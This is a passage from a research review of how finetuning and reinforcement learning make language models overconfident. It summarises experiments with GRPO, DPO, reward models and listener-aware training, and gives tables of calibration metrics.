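The researchers tested this in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models, sampling 50 answers per question. Nearly all base models, which have had only pretraining, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even those with under a billion parameters. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident.

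One comparison followed a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model through two stages of finetuning. The model was still fairly well calibrated after supervised finetuning, in which it learns to reproduce example responses, but much less so after DPO. This fits the theory, since supervised finetuning uses the log loss and DPO doesn't. However, the DPO stage used general preferences between chat responses, so the comparison doesn't directly test correctness-only training.

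*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) credits Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and Tian and colleagues (2023), among others, with observing the contrast between base and tuned models. It adds that Zhu and colleagues (2023) identified instruction tuning and synthetic data as the main causes. Newer work also points to the chat format. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a 2026 finding that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

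Tuned models can also give consistent answers to one wording of a question but different answers when it is rephrased. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on rephrased questions, and the chat model's answers depended more on the phrasing. Repeatedly asking it a question in the same words could therefore make it look surer than it is.

Base models are not calibrated on every task. They were underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics, because their most common answer was almost always right but many samples disagreed with it. Concentrating samples on the most common answer could improve calibration here, at least at first. If 70% of samples agree on answers that are right 95% of the time, raising agreement to 95% makes confidence match accuracy, and raising it further makes the model overconfident.

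### Dividing by the standard deviation

The training algorithm can also cause overconfidence. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that GRPO can make a model overconfident because it divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, even when the reward favors honest probabilities.

The models had to state the probability of a yes-or-no outcome that was partly random. Their reward was the logarithm of the probability they had given to what actually happened, which is a proper scoring rule. In a simulation with 20 categories of question, each with its own true rate of "yes", GRPO pushed the stated probability to 99% wherever the true rate was above one half and to 1% wherever it was below.

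Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B on real biological data to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes.

| Training method | Simulation: ECE | Simulation: AUROC | Gene experiment: ECE | Gene experiment: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
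| PPO, an older method with a critic | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

Accuracy was nearly the same for every method, since it depended only on whether the stated probability was on the right side of 50%. The researchers took the gene result for GRPO from late in training, after the reward on validation data had started to fall, because they wanted to see where training would lead. Stopping earlier might have given a better-calibrated model.

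To see why the division matters, suppose an outcome has a 70% chance of being "yes", and half the responses in a large group state 70% while the other half state 90%.

| Outcome | Reward for stating 70% | Reward for stating 90% | Advantage of stating 90%, without division | Advantage of stating 90%, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (70% of the time) | −0.36 | −0.11 | +0.13 | +1 |
| No (30% of the time) | −1.20 | −2.30 | −0.55 | −1 |
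| Average | −0.61 | −0.76 | −0.08 | +0.40 |

Stating 90% brings a small gain when the outcome is "yes" and a large loss when it is "no", but the division makes the two the same size. Overstating the probability then produces an average gain because "yes" is more common. Stating 99% instead of 90% gives the same +0.40, which helps explain why the simulated models moved all the way to the end of the scale.

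Bereket and Leskovec rewarded a stated probability, so their result doesn't directly apply to correctness-only training, where the advantage doesn't depend on the stated confidence.

The division can still speed up concentration. In the example with answers A and B, GRPO pushes the model toward A with or without the division. The division makes the push about 3 times as strong when the model already answers A 90% of the time, and 10 times as strong at 99%. Removing the division would slow the concentration but not change where it ends. This is an inference from the formulas that Bereket and Leskovec didn't test.

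### Answering after the decision is made

A model that reasons before answering may have settled on an answer well before it writes one. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affects token probabilities. The researchers trained 1.7, 4 and 8 billion-parameter Qwen3 models to answer multiple-choice common-sense questions and to judge whether a prompt was safe. Each task had 500 training examples and a second dataset to test whether the results carried over.

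The study compared supervised finetuning with GRPO, which used a reward of 1 or 0 and no penalty for drift. It measured confidence as the probability of the answer token, such as "B" or "Unsafe". The results are averages over the three model sizes.

| Dataset | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: supervised | Accuracy: GRPO | ECE: base | ECE: supervised | ECE: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (trained on) | 75% | 76% | 80% | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
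| OpenBookQA (new) | 86% | 87% | 91% | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| OpenAI Moderation (trained on) | 79% | 86% | 89% | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| XSTest (new) | 80% | 83% | 85% | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

GRPO gave the most accurate models on average, and supervised finetuning gave the best calibrated ones. GRPO lowered the expected calibration error (ECE), but only because the models made fewer mistakes. Their confidence hardly moved from where it started, near 100%, and a model that is always almost 100% confident has an ECE close to its error rate. The GRPO models' error rates on the four datasets were about 20%, 9%, 11% and 15%, and their ECEs were 0.19, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.15.

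Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the models before GRPO training. In 95% to nearly 100% of responses, depending on the model and task, the answer token had a probability above 0.99. They concluded that GRPO had no calibrated responses to reinforce. Even if it had, a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones would not have favored those responses for their calibration. The shortage is a bigger obstacle for rewards that do score confidence.

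Low stated confidence is similarly rare. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model samples, so even a reward for calibration can rarely reinforce low confidence early in training.

Yaldiz and colleagues then took responses that the model had given with near certainty and replaced the reasoning in each with reasoning from another example that had led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. They call the answer token an "extraction step" because it copies out the conclusion of the reasoning. Its probability shows how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, rather than how likely that answer is to be right.

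The swap is good evidence for this diagnosis. If the model judged the question afresh when it produced the answer token, reasoning taken from another example should have lowered its confidence. The uncertainty could still show up elsewhere, for example if separate attempts at the same question reach different answers.

Their remedy also supports the diagnosis. They excluded the answer token from the GRPO update and trained it separately, toward certainty when the answer was right and toward equal probability for every option when it was wrong. This lowered the ECE by 3 to 8 percentage points in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and accuracy was close to that of ordinary GRPO.

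The comparison between supervised finetuning and GRPO is harder to interpret. The datasets had no worked reasoning to imitate, so the supervised models answered immediately, while the GRPO models reasoned first. Part of the difference in calibration may therefore come from the reasoning rather than the reward. The experiments also covered only one family of fairly small models.

This kind of overconfidence matters most to software that reads token probabilities. A moderation system might send a prompt to a human whenever the model's confidence falls below 90%. If that confidence is almost always above 99%, the human will see very few of the model's mistakes.

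### Wording that goes with right answers

Training can also favor a way of speaking because it happens to accompany right answers. Suppose that, among a model's responses to one question, 80% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones sound confident. If a random right response is paired with a random wrong one, there are four possibilities: both sound confident, only the right one does, only the wrong one does, or neither does.

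| Right response | Wrong response | Share of pairs | Wording in the preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| confident | hedged | 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% | confident |
| hedged | confident | 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% | hedged |
| confident | confident | 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% | same in both |
| hedged | hedged | 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% | same in both |

When one response sounds confident and the other hedged, correctness-only training favors the confident one 73% of the time. If the figures were reversed, so that 60% of right responses and 80% of wrong ones sounded confident, it would favor the hedged response 73% of the time.

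Reinforcement learning works the same way. If a share $r$ of the responses is right, and confident wording appears in a share $s_1$ of right responses and $s_0$ of wrong ones, the covariance between reward and confident wording is

$$r(1-r)(s_1 - s_0)$$

Correctness-only training pushes a model toward confident wording when the covariance between confidence and correctness is positive, and toward hedging when it is negative. Ma and colleagues assume a positive covariance in their proof that improving an overconfident model's accuracy conflicts with improving its calibration.

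A model whose hedges are informative sounds more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, so $s_1$ is larger than $s_0$. Correctness-only training then favors confident wording, which puts the hedges that are useful to readers at risk.

A model can shift toward confident wording without becoming overconfident. Suppose 80% of right responses and 60% of wrong ones sound confident. If half the responses are right before training, 70% of all responses sound confident. If training only removed the wrong responses, that share would rise to 80%, and the increase would be justified by the model's higher accuracy. This is consistent with the earlier result that a reward based on the answer alone doesn't, on average, favor any particular wording once the model has chosen its answer.

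A model uses the same weights for every question, so if it learns to write "It's certainly" where that wording goes with right answers, it may also start writing it where its answers are wrong. That would probably make it overconfident. Word order also matters, because when a model writes "I'm certain it's" before its answer, training can reinforce that opening if right answers tend to follow it.

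No experiment here tests the whole chain. A full test would require measuring $s_1$ and $s_0$ within individual questions, training on correctness alone, and checking whether the wording moves in the predicted direction, especially in wrong answers. But there is evidence on parts of the chain.

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin et al., 2026) measured how often five open models hedge when nobody asks about their confidence. The models answered 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one missing a key detail. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging was only a weak signal of whether an answer was wrong (AUROC 0.56), but the difference would still make training that rewards correct answers favor confident wording. If the same rates held within a single question, and a right answer were paired with a wrong one, the confident answer would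 be the right one in about 72% of the pairs where only one was hedged.

The link between hedging and wrong answers may not hold within a single question. Models might hedge more on hard questions, which they also get wrong more often, without hedging more on their wrong attempts at any one question. Both forms of training compare responses to the same question, so a difference between easy and hard questions alone would not push confidence up or down. Sadi and colleagues found that the link remained after allowing for differences between questions and between models. But each model answered each version only once, so they couldn't directly compare its right and wrong attempts.

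The closest test of what training does comes from Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO, rewarding only correctness, and measured how often it expressed uncertainty in its reasoning on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. They counted self-corrections, hedges and admissions of missing knowledge, adjusting for length. The model corrected itself much less often after training than before.

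The derivation predicts this if such phrases appear more often in failed attempts. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that other reasoning models' incorrect responses did contain more hedges and more words like "alternatively" and "however". Another, simpler explanation is that a model that reasons better makes fewer mistakes to correct. These phrases also came from the reasoning, which a reader may never see, so a drop there doesn't show that the final answer sounds more confident.

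Training may also push confidence in different directions at different stages. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tracked the word "wait" through the training of reasoning models. The word came from earlier training, not from reinforcement learning, and how informative it was about an answer varied with the training recipe and the stage. A phrase that signals an error early in training may therefore become less informative later.

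### How human-preference training differs

Many chat models also go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the chat model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This reward can depend directly on how confident a response sounds.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave reward models two copies of the same response, one with an added confidence rating of 7 to 10 out of 10 and the other with a rating of 0 to 3. For responses that the dataset marked as good, one widely used reward model scored the confident copy higher 2,884 times and the unconfident copy higher 89 times. For responses marked as bad, it still scored the confident copy higher more often, by 2,598 to 374.

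The bias was strong enough to change which response won. When neither response stated a confidence, this reward model scored the good response higher than the bad one 2,737 times out of 2,968. When the good response came with low confidence and the bad one with high confidence, it scored the bad one higher 1,754 times and the good one higher 1,198 times. The answer-matching program used in correctness-only training has no such bias.

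The effect on the trained models was less uniform. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF worsened calibration, but in their results ECE fell in 13 of 24 comparisons with the model before RLHF, often alongside a gain in accuracy. The harm was clearer when the training prompts asked for a confidence score and the biased reward model judged the whole response. The Llama 3 model trained this way had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.52 on all six datasets when it answered directly, so its stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

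Developers often start correctness-only training from a chat model that has already been through RLHF, which may have trained it to sound sure.

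## Results of rewarding only correct answers in reinforcement learning

Three groups of researchers trained open models with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, and measured the models' stated confidence before and after. The models became more accurate at the tasks they trained on, and their stated confidence usually rose even closer to 100%. Expected calibration error (ECE) often fell, but mainly because accuracy rose towards their already high confidence. In most cases, stated confidence after training was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

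### Training on questions with missing evidence

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two paragraphs that are mixed with irrelevant ones. They altered 20,000 training questions so that a third kept both relevant paragraphs, a third kept one and a third kept neither. They used GRPO with one reward for matching the answer key exactly and another for following the required format. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so it can't explain the overconfidence they found.

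The correctness-only model never had to state its confidence during training. At test time, after the model answered, the researchers added the beginning of a sentence about its confidence, which the model completed with a number from 0 to 100.

| Test questions | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: after | ECE: before | ECE: after | AUROC: before | AUROC: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, all evidence present | 39.7% | 63.0% | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
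| HotpotQA, evidence removed as in training | 30.4% | 46.0% | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Average of six other datasets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

After training, the ECE in every row equals the share of wrong answers and the AUROC is 0.50, as happens when a model states 100% confidence nearly every time.

If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is simply its average confidence $\bar{c}$ minus its accuracy $a$:

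$$\text{ECE} = \bar{c} - a$$

By this formula, the base model's average confidence was about 93%, both on HotpotQA and on the other datasets. Training raised it by about 7 percentage points in both cases. On HotpotQA with all the evidence, accuracy rose by 23 points, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank by 16. On the other datasets accuracy barely changed, so the gap grew by 6.

Damani and colleagues write that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration. For this model, ECE rose on the other datasets but fell on HotpotQA. It fell there because the model's answers were correct more often while its stated confidence stayed near certainty, which doesn't mean that the model learned anything about its own reliability.

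The results for the six other datasets show how much depends on the questions.

| Dataset | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: after | ECE: before | ECE: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 13.5% | 12.4% | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 39.5% | 39.5% | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 46.8% | 38.6% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 57.8% | 62.2% | 0.37 | 0.38 |
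| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.5% | 80.1% | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 88.6% | 90.8% | 0.00 | 0.09 |

The trained model looks well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.09, only because the questions are easy for it. Damani and colleagues call this a spurious correlation. The model's stated confidence is about the same on SimpleQA, where it is wrong seven times out of eight. A user who learned to trust the model on common-sense questions would have no warning that its answers about obscure facts are much less reliable.

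The reader who gains 1 point by accepting a right answer and loses 4 by accepting a wrong one would score about −200 by accepting 100 HotpotQA answers from the base model, and −85 by accepting 100 from the trained model. Training helped this reader a good deal, but only by making the model more accurate. To gain points while accepting every answer, the reader needs a model that is right more than 80% of the time. In these tests, the trained model clearly exceeded that only on CommonsenseQA.

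One of the paper's examples shows the difference in wording. A question asks for the nationality of Jacques Sernas, a Lithuanian-born French actor, and the relevant paragraphs are missing. The base model looks for clues in the remaining paragraphs, writes that it can't be 100% confident without direct information, and answers "Italian" with 80% confidence. The trained model writes only that Sernas was an American actor. Both answers are wrong, but only the base model's text contains a warning. However, only the base model's prompt had asked for an analysis of confidence.

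### Mathematics and other starting models

Damani and colleagues trained another copy of the base model on 15,000 problems from Big-Math, a large collection of mathematics problems. They kept only problems with numerical answers, which a program can mark reliably.

| Test questions | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: after | ECE: before | ECE: after | AUROC: before | AUROC: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
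| Average of three mathematics datasets | 56.1% | 72.9% | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Average of five other datasets | 47.8% | 52.5% | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The pattern is the same as for HotpotQA. On GSM8K, one of the three mathematics datasets, the trained model was right 90.6% of the time and had an excellent ECE of 0.05. But its AUROC was 0.47, so its confidence did not help readers find the 9% of answers that were wrong.

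This model did not always state 100% confidence. On HotpotQA, 50% of its answers were wrong, but its ECE was 0.55. ECE can exceed the error rate only if some answers received a confidence lower than their accuracy. These lower confidences did not help distinguish wrong answers from correct ones, since the AUROC was 0.50, which is chance level.

The researchers also repeated the HotpotQA training with two other models.

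| Starting model | Test questions | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: after | ECE: before | ECE: after | AUROC: before | AUROC: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | HotpotQA | 16.4% | 61.7% | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | Other datasets | 47.8% | 50.8% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 61.1% | 62.7% | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | Other datasets | 62.8% | 65.5% | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

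With these models, ECE on the other datasets hardly changed, so the worsening with Qwen2.5-7B is not a general result. Qwen3-8B became slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones on those datasets. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was already 61% before training and rose by less than 2 points, and its ECE didn't fall. This supports the idea that the large falls in ECE elsewhere came from large gains in accuracy.

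### Prompting the trained model to look for doubts

Damani and colleagues tested whether a model trained only for correctness can still report its uncertainty accurately with the right prompt. They gave the HotpotQA-trained Qwen2.5-7B model a detailed prompt to list specific ways its answer could be wrong before stating its confidence.

On HotpotQA, the average response grew from 92 to 224 tokens, but expected calibration error (ECE) fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. With the same prompt, a model trained with a reward for calibration had an ECE of 0.03.

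Even the small improvement may not reflect self-assessment. The prompted model was right 62.3% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.35. A model with the same accuracy that stated 96% confidence in every answer would have the same ECE and Brier score. The analysis could therefore have lowered the model's stated confidence by about 4 points on every answer without making it more informative. The paper doesn't give an AUROC for this test, which would show whether this happened.

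The detailed prompt had a larger effect on the six other datasets, where it lowered ECE from 0.46 to 0.39, about the same as the base model's 0.40. Since the base model's prompt had also asked it to analyse its confidence, the apparent harm from training seen on these datasets could come largely from the different prompts. A fair comparison would give both models the same instructions, but the researchers didn't test the base model with the detailed prompt.

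### Confidence when the evidence disappears

Tan and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking for a confidence number throughout training. In their correctness-only runs, the model earned the same formatting reward for any valid number from 0 to 100. They told the model in the prompt that higher confidence would raise its score on right answers and lower it on wrong ones, but this was false under the correctness-only reward.

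They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, for 500 steps on HotpotQA questions with some of the evidence removed. As in the first experiment, they didn't divide by the standard deviation. Before reinforcement learning, they briefly finetuned the model to follow the output format, and the "before" figures below describe the model between these two stages. Average confidence is the accuracy plus the reported gap between confidence and accuracy.

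| Relevant sources included | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: after | Average confidence: before | Average confidence: after | AUROC: before | AUROC: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 44% | 63% | 91% | 99% | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| one | 27% | 43% | 81% | 97% | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| neither | 12% | 21% | 72% | 94% | 0.65 | 0.53 |

The model was already badly overconfident before training, but its confidence was 19 points lower on questions with neither relevant source than on questions with both. After training, its confidence was only 5 points lower, even though its accuracy was 42 points lower. A user would see 94% confidence on questions that the model got wrong about four times out of five.

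These results also show that ECE can rise on the task a model trains on. Across all questions, accuracy rose from 28% to 42%, but average confidence rose slightly more, from 81% to 97%, and ECE went from 0.53 to 0.55. ECE fell from 0.47 to 0.36 where both sources were present and rose from 0.60 to 0.74 where neither was. Whether ECE improves therefore depends on how much further confidence can rise, as well as on how much accuracy improves.

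On the other three datasets, confidence started at 90% or more and had little room to rise, so ECE fell.

| Dataset | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: after | Average confidence: before | Average confidence: after | ECE: before | ECE: after | AUROC: before | AUROC: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, all evidence present | 44% | 66% | 90% | 99% | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Big-Math | 25% | 67% | 95% | 99% | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
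| DeepMath-103K (harder mathematics) | 16% | 42% | 93% | 99% | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

Tan and colleagues divided the Big-Math problems into three groups by difficulty. After training, the model solved 95% of the easiest group and 32% of the hardest, and its average confidence was about 99% on both groups.

The "before" figures depend heavily on the output format. The original Qwen 2.5 3B model solved 25% of Big-Math problems when it had to respond in JSON and 56% in XML. On HotpotQA, it solved 44% in JSON and 5% in XML. Some of the accuracy gain from training may therefore come from learning to work within a format, and the accompanying fall in ECE would also be an artifact of the format. On Big-Math, ECE fell by 0.38 compared with the finetuned starting model but by only 0.07 compared with the original model in XML. The confidence and AUROC after training don't depend on the choice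 of starting point.

### A model that kept some of its discrimination

Qwen 3 4B, a newer model that Tan and colleagues trained on the questions with missing evidence, behaved differently.

| Relevant sources included | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: after | Average confidence: before | Average confidence: after | AUROC: before | AUROC: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 54% | 67% | 95% | 94% | 0.59 | 0.61 |
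| one | 29% | 43% | 73% | 80% | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| neither | 11% | 21% | 57% | 70% | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Over all the questions, the model's AUROC fell only from 0.76 to 0.74, so its confidence remained a useful signal. That confidence was still far too high where evidence was missing, but users could learn that an answer given with 70% confidence was much less likely to be correct than one given with 94%. Correctness-only training therefore doesn't always destroy a model's ability to separate correct answers from wrong ones by confidence.

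It isn't clear why this model kept what Qwen 2.5 3B lost. It discriminated better before training and trained for 200 steps instead of 500. Its prompt also defined confidence as the probability of being right and stated that the model's score would depend on calibration. Varying these factors one at a time could show which of them mattered.

The same model had an AUROC of 0.72 after correctness-only training on DeepMath-103K, but many of its responses in that run were in an invalid format, which distorts both accuracy and calibration. Tan and colleagues also trained Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google. They found that rewards closer to correctness-only training generally produced more overconfidence across models and datasets, except in that DeepMath-103K run.

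### More right answers and more wrong ones

Tan and colleagues also used a language model to classify each of Qwen 3 4B's responses as an attempt to answer or an abstention. When neither relevant source was present, Qwen abstained 26.6% of the time before correctness-only training and 6.0% afterwards.

| Response | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 11 | 21 |
| Wrong answer | 62 | 73 |
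| Abstention | 27 | 6 |

The number of right answers nearly doubled, a clear success by the measure used in training, but the model also gave 11 more wrong answers per 100 questions. The reader from the earlier example, who loses 4 points on a wrong answer, would be worse off for accepting everything, because the 10 extra right answers add 10 points and the 11 extra wrong ones lose 44.

Where both sources were present, the model almost never abstained even before training, and training reduced wrong answers from 45 to 33 per 100. Across all questions, wrong answers fell slightly, from 55 to 54 per 100. The harm was concentrated on the questions the model had the least basis for answering.

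Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing predicts this effect. It is clearer here than in the preference-tuning experiment described earlier, where abstention showed no consistent trend. That may be because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own abstentions, while the preference-tuning data contained none.

### Information that doesn't reach the reader

A model's token probabilities can distinguish right answers from wrong ones even when its stated confidence can't. Ma and colleagues measured both in Qwen3-8B, before and after GRPO training on mathematics. They turned off the model's "thinking" mode and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems.

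| Confidence measured | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: after | ECE: before | ECE: after | AUROC: before | AUROC: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 46.4% | 57.4% | 0.435 | 0.372 | 0.609 | 0.532 |
| Token probabilities | 49.0% | 60.4% | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.796 | 0.749 |

The ECE and AUROC of stated confidence both fell on all five sets. Token probabilities also lost some discrimination but remained much more informative than stated confidence.

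ECE can fall just because accuracy improves, so Ma and colleagues also report a "positive calibration error", which looks only at bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. They conclude that correctness-only training makes overconfidence worse. Their conclusion holds for token probabilities, where this error rose from 0.312 to 0.362, but not for stated confidence, where it fell from 0.426 to 0.363.

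The paper's results also conflict with its formula for the measure. The formula can never give a value larger than ECE, but several of the reported values are larger. They may be averages over the overconfident answers alone, in which case they can rise even if fewer answers are overconfident.

Damani and colleagues found a similar split in their HotpotQA-trained model, whose stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 on HotpotQA, while the average probability of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72. Nearly all of these probabilities must have been high, since their ECE was 0.36, but they were a little higher for right answers. The token probabilities were not reliable on every dataset. Their AUROC on the others ranged from 0.42 on SimpleQA to 0.79 on MATH-500.

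After training on correctness, the model retained some information about which answers were likely to be right, but the training did not reward it for putting that information into the text, where a reader could use it.

### Reasoning at greater length

Some research on reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, is more hopeful. Damani and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon et al., 2025) and *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei et al., 2025) as finding that these models can improve their calibration through slow thinking and introspection. This seems to conflict with the results above, since correctness rewards are a large part of their training.

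The conflict is smaller than it looks, because none of these experiments shows how correctness-only training affects the confidence of a model that reasons for thousands of tokens. The correctness-only model of Damani et al. used an average of 92 tokens per response on HotpotQA, which leaves little room to explore alternatives. Ma et al. and Tan et al. turned off the separate reasoning mode in models that had one. A model that reasons at length might try several approaches and lower its confidence when they lead to different answers.

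However, the reward would reinforce such deliberation only if it led to more correct answers. A finished reasoning model also differs from an ordinary chat model in its training data and other stages of training, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

Mei and colleagues also found that reasoning models are overconfident and can become more so as they reason more deeply. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) found that finetuning for reasoning often made models worse at declining questions they should not answer. This agrees with the fall in abstention in Qwen 3 4B. A model can therefore become better at giving a numerical confidence for its answers and still answer questions it should decline.

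### Evidence from frontier models

The largest model in the three training experiments has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models probably have. Larger models may start with better discrimination and keep more of it, as Qwen 3 4B did compared with Qwen 2.5 3B. They also know more, so if they always sounded certain, they would mislead readers less often on ordinary questions, but their errors on difficult ones would be just as hard to spot.

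Public measurements of the newest models don't settle this. The public reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked contained no calibration results, and Lei and colleagues recorded only whether models answered or declined. In their tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to answer more of the unanswerable questions than GPT-5 did, as one would expect if training for correctness encouraged guessing. But Gemini 3.5 Flash, also a capable modern model, declined most of them.

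Neither result is strong evidence about the effects of correctness-only training, because developers of commercial models combine correctness rewards with human preferences, safety training and other methods, any of which could change how often a model declines or how sure it sounds. Outside researchers can test only the finished product. To find out what the correctness reward contributed, a developer would have to measure the model's confidence immediately before and after that stage of training, using the same prompt.

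## Results of preferring correct answers, judged by a simulated listener

The reinforcement learning experiments measured the confidence a model states as a number. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues instead used a simulated listener to judge how confident each whole response sounded. They compared correctness-only training with listener-aware training on six models. Correctness-only training made the base models more accurate but did little to help the listener tell right answers from wrong ones.

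### A listener that judges only the phrasing

Every model was trained on the TriviaQA responses described earlier, all generated by the base version of Mistral-7B. The listener was also Mistral-7B. It was prompted to pretend it knew nothing about the world, ignore whether the answer seemed right, and accept any answer that sounded confident. Two worked examples showed it accepting a response given with 100% certainty and rejecting one described as a random guess. The probability that the listener assigned to accepting an answer was used as its confidence in that answer.

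The listener did not reliably ignore its own knowledge. It accepted most responses when the same model had answered the questions. The researchers therefore replaced the answer with a placeholder wherever it appeared in a response, so the listener saw, for example, "I'm certain it's" followed by a blank.

Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, give another reason for masking. They asked ten models to judge how sure another person was from phrases such as "highly unlikely". Seven models gave numbers close to people's, but whether the statement was true affected the models' numbers much more than people's. A listener that could see the answers might therefore credit a model for being right instead of judging how sure the model sounded. Masking also has a drawback, because a human reader sees the answer and may find it implausible.

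To turn the listener's probabilities into decisions, the researchers set the acceptance threshold at 0.66, the median for the training responses. An "accepted" response is therefore one that sounded more confident than a typical Mistral response. About half of the training responses would have passed regardless of how many were correct. Precision and recall depend on this threshold, but AUROC and expected calibration error (ECE) don't.

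### What the listener-aware preferences teach

Listener-aware training ranks the four possible outcomes as follows:

$$\text{(right, accepted)} = \text{(wrong, rejected)} > \text{(right, rejected)} > \text{(wrong, accepted)}$$

The top two outcomes are equal because the listener decides correctly in both. The ranking favors caution because accepting a wrong answer is the worst outcome.

Because of this ranking, listener-aware training preferred the hedged wrong answer to the hedged right one in the earlier example about Australia's capital. The aim of this seemingly perverse preference is to make the model hedge when its answer is wrong.

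The ranking produces five types of pair, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used 2,757 of each, or 13,785 in total. The right answer is preferred in two types and the wrong answer in one. In the other two, both responses are right or both are wrong. The training data therefore favor correctness overall, but less consistently than correctness-only training does.

The data also favor sounding unsure, because the rejected response is preferred to the accepted one in two types of pair, and the reverse is true in only one. This may be partly why listener-aware training made models hedge and abstain more.

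### Six models, trained two ways

The researchers trained the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. They tested each on 1,000 new TriviaQA questions and averaged the results over three training runs.

| Starting model | Training | AUROC | ECE | Precision | Recall | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | none | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.8% |
| | correctness-only | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 8.9% |
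| | listener-aware | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 25.3% |
| Llama3-8B base | none | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 13.2% |
| | correctness-only | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 9.6% |
| | listener-aware | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 35.4% |
| Llama3-70B base | none | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 12.9% |
| | correctness-only | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 12.2% |
| | listener-aware | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 32.8% |
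| Mistral-7B chat | none | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 13.8% |
| | correctness-only | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 5.5% |
| | listener-aware | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 29.4% |
| Llama3-8B chat | none | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 2.9% |
| | correctness-only | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 9.4% |
| | listener-aware | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 8.5% |
| Llama3-70B chat | none | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 2.3% |
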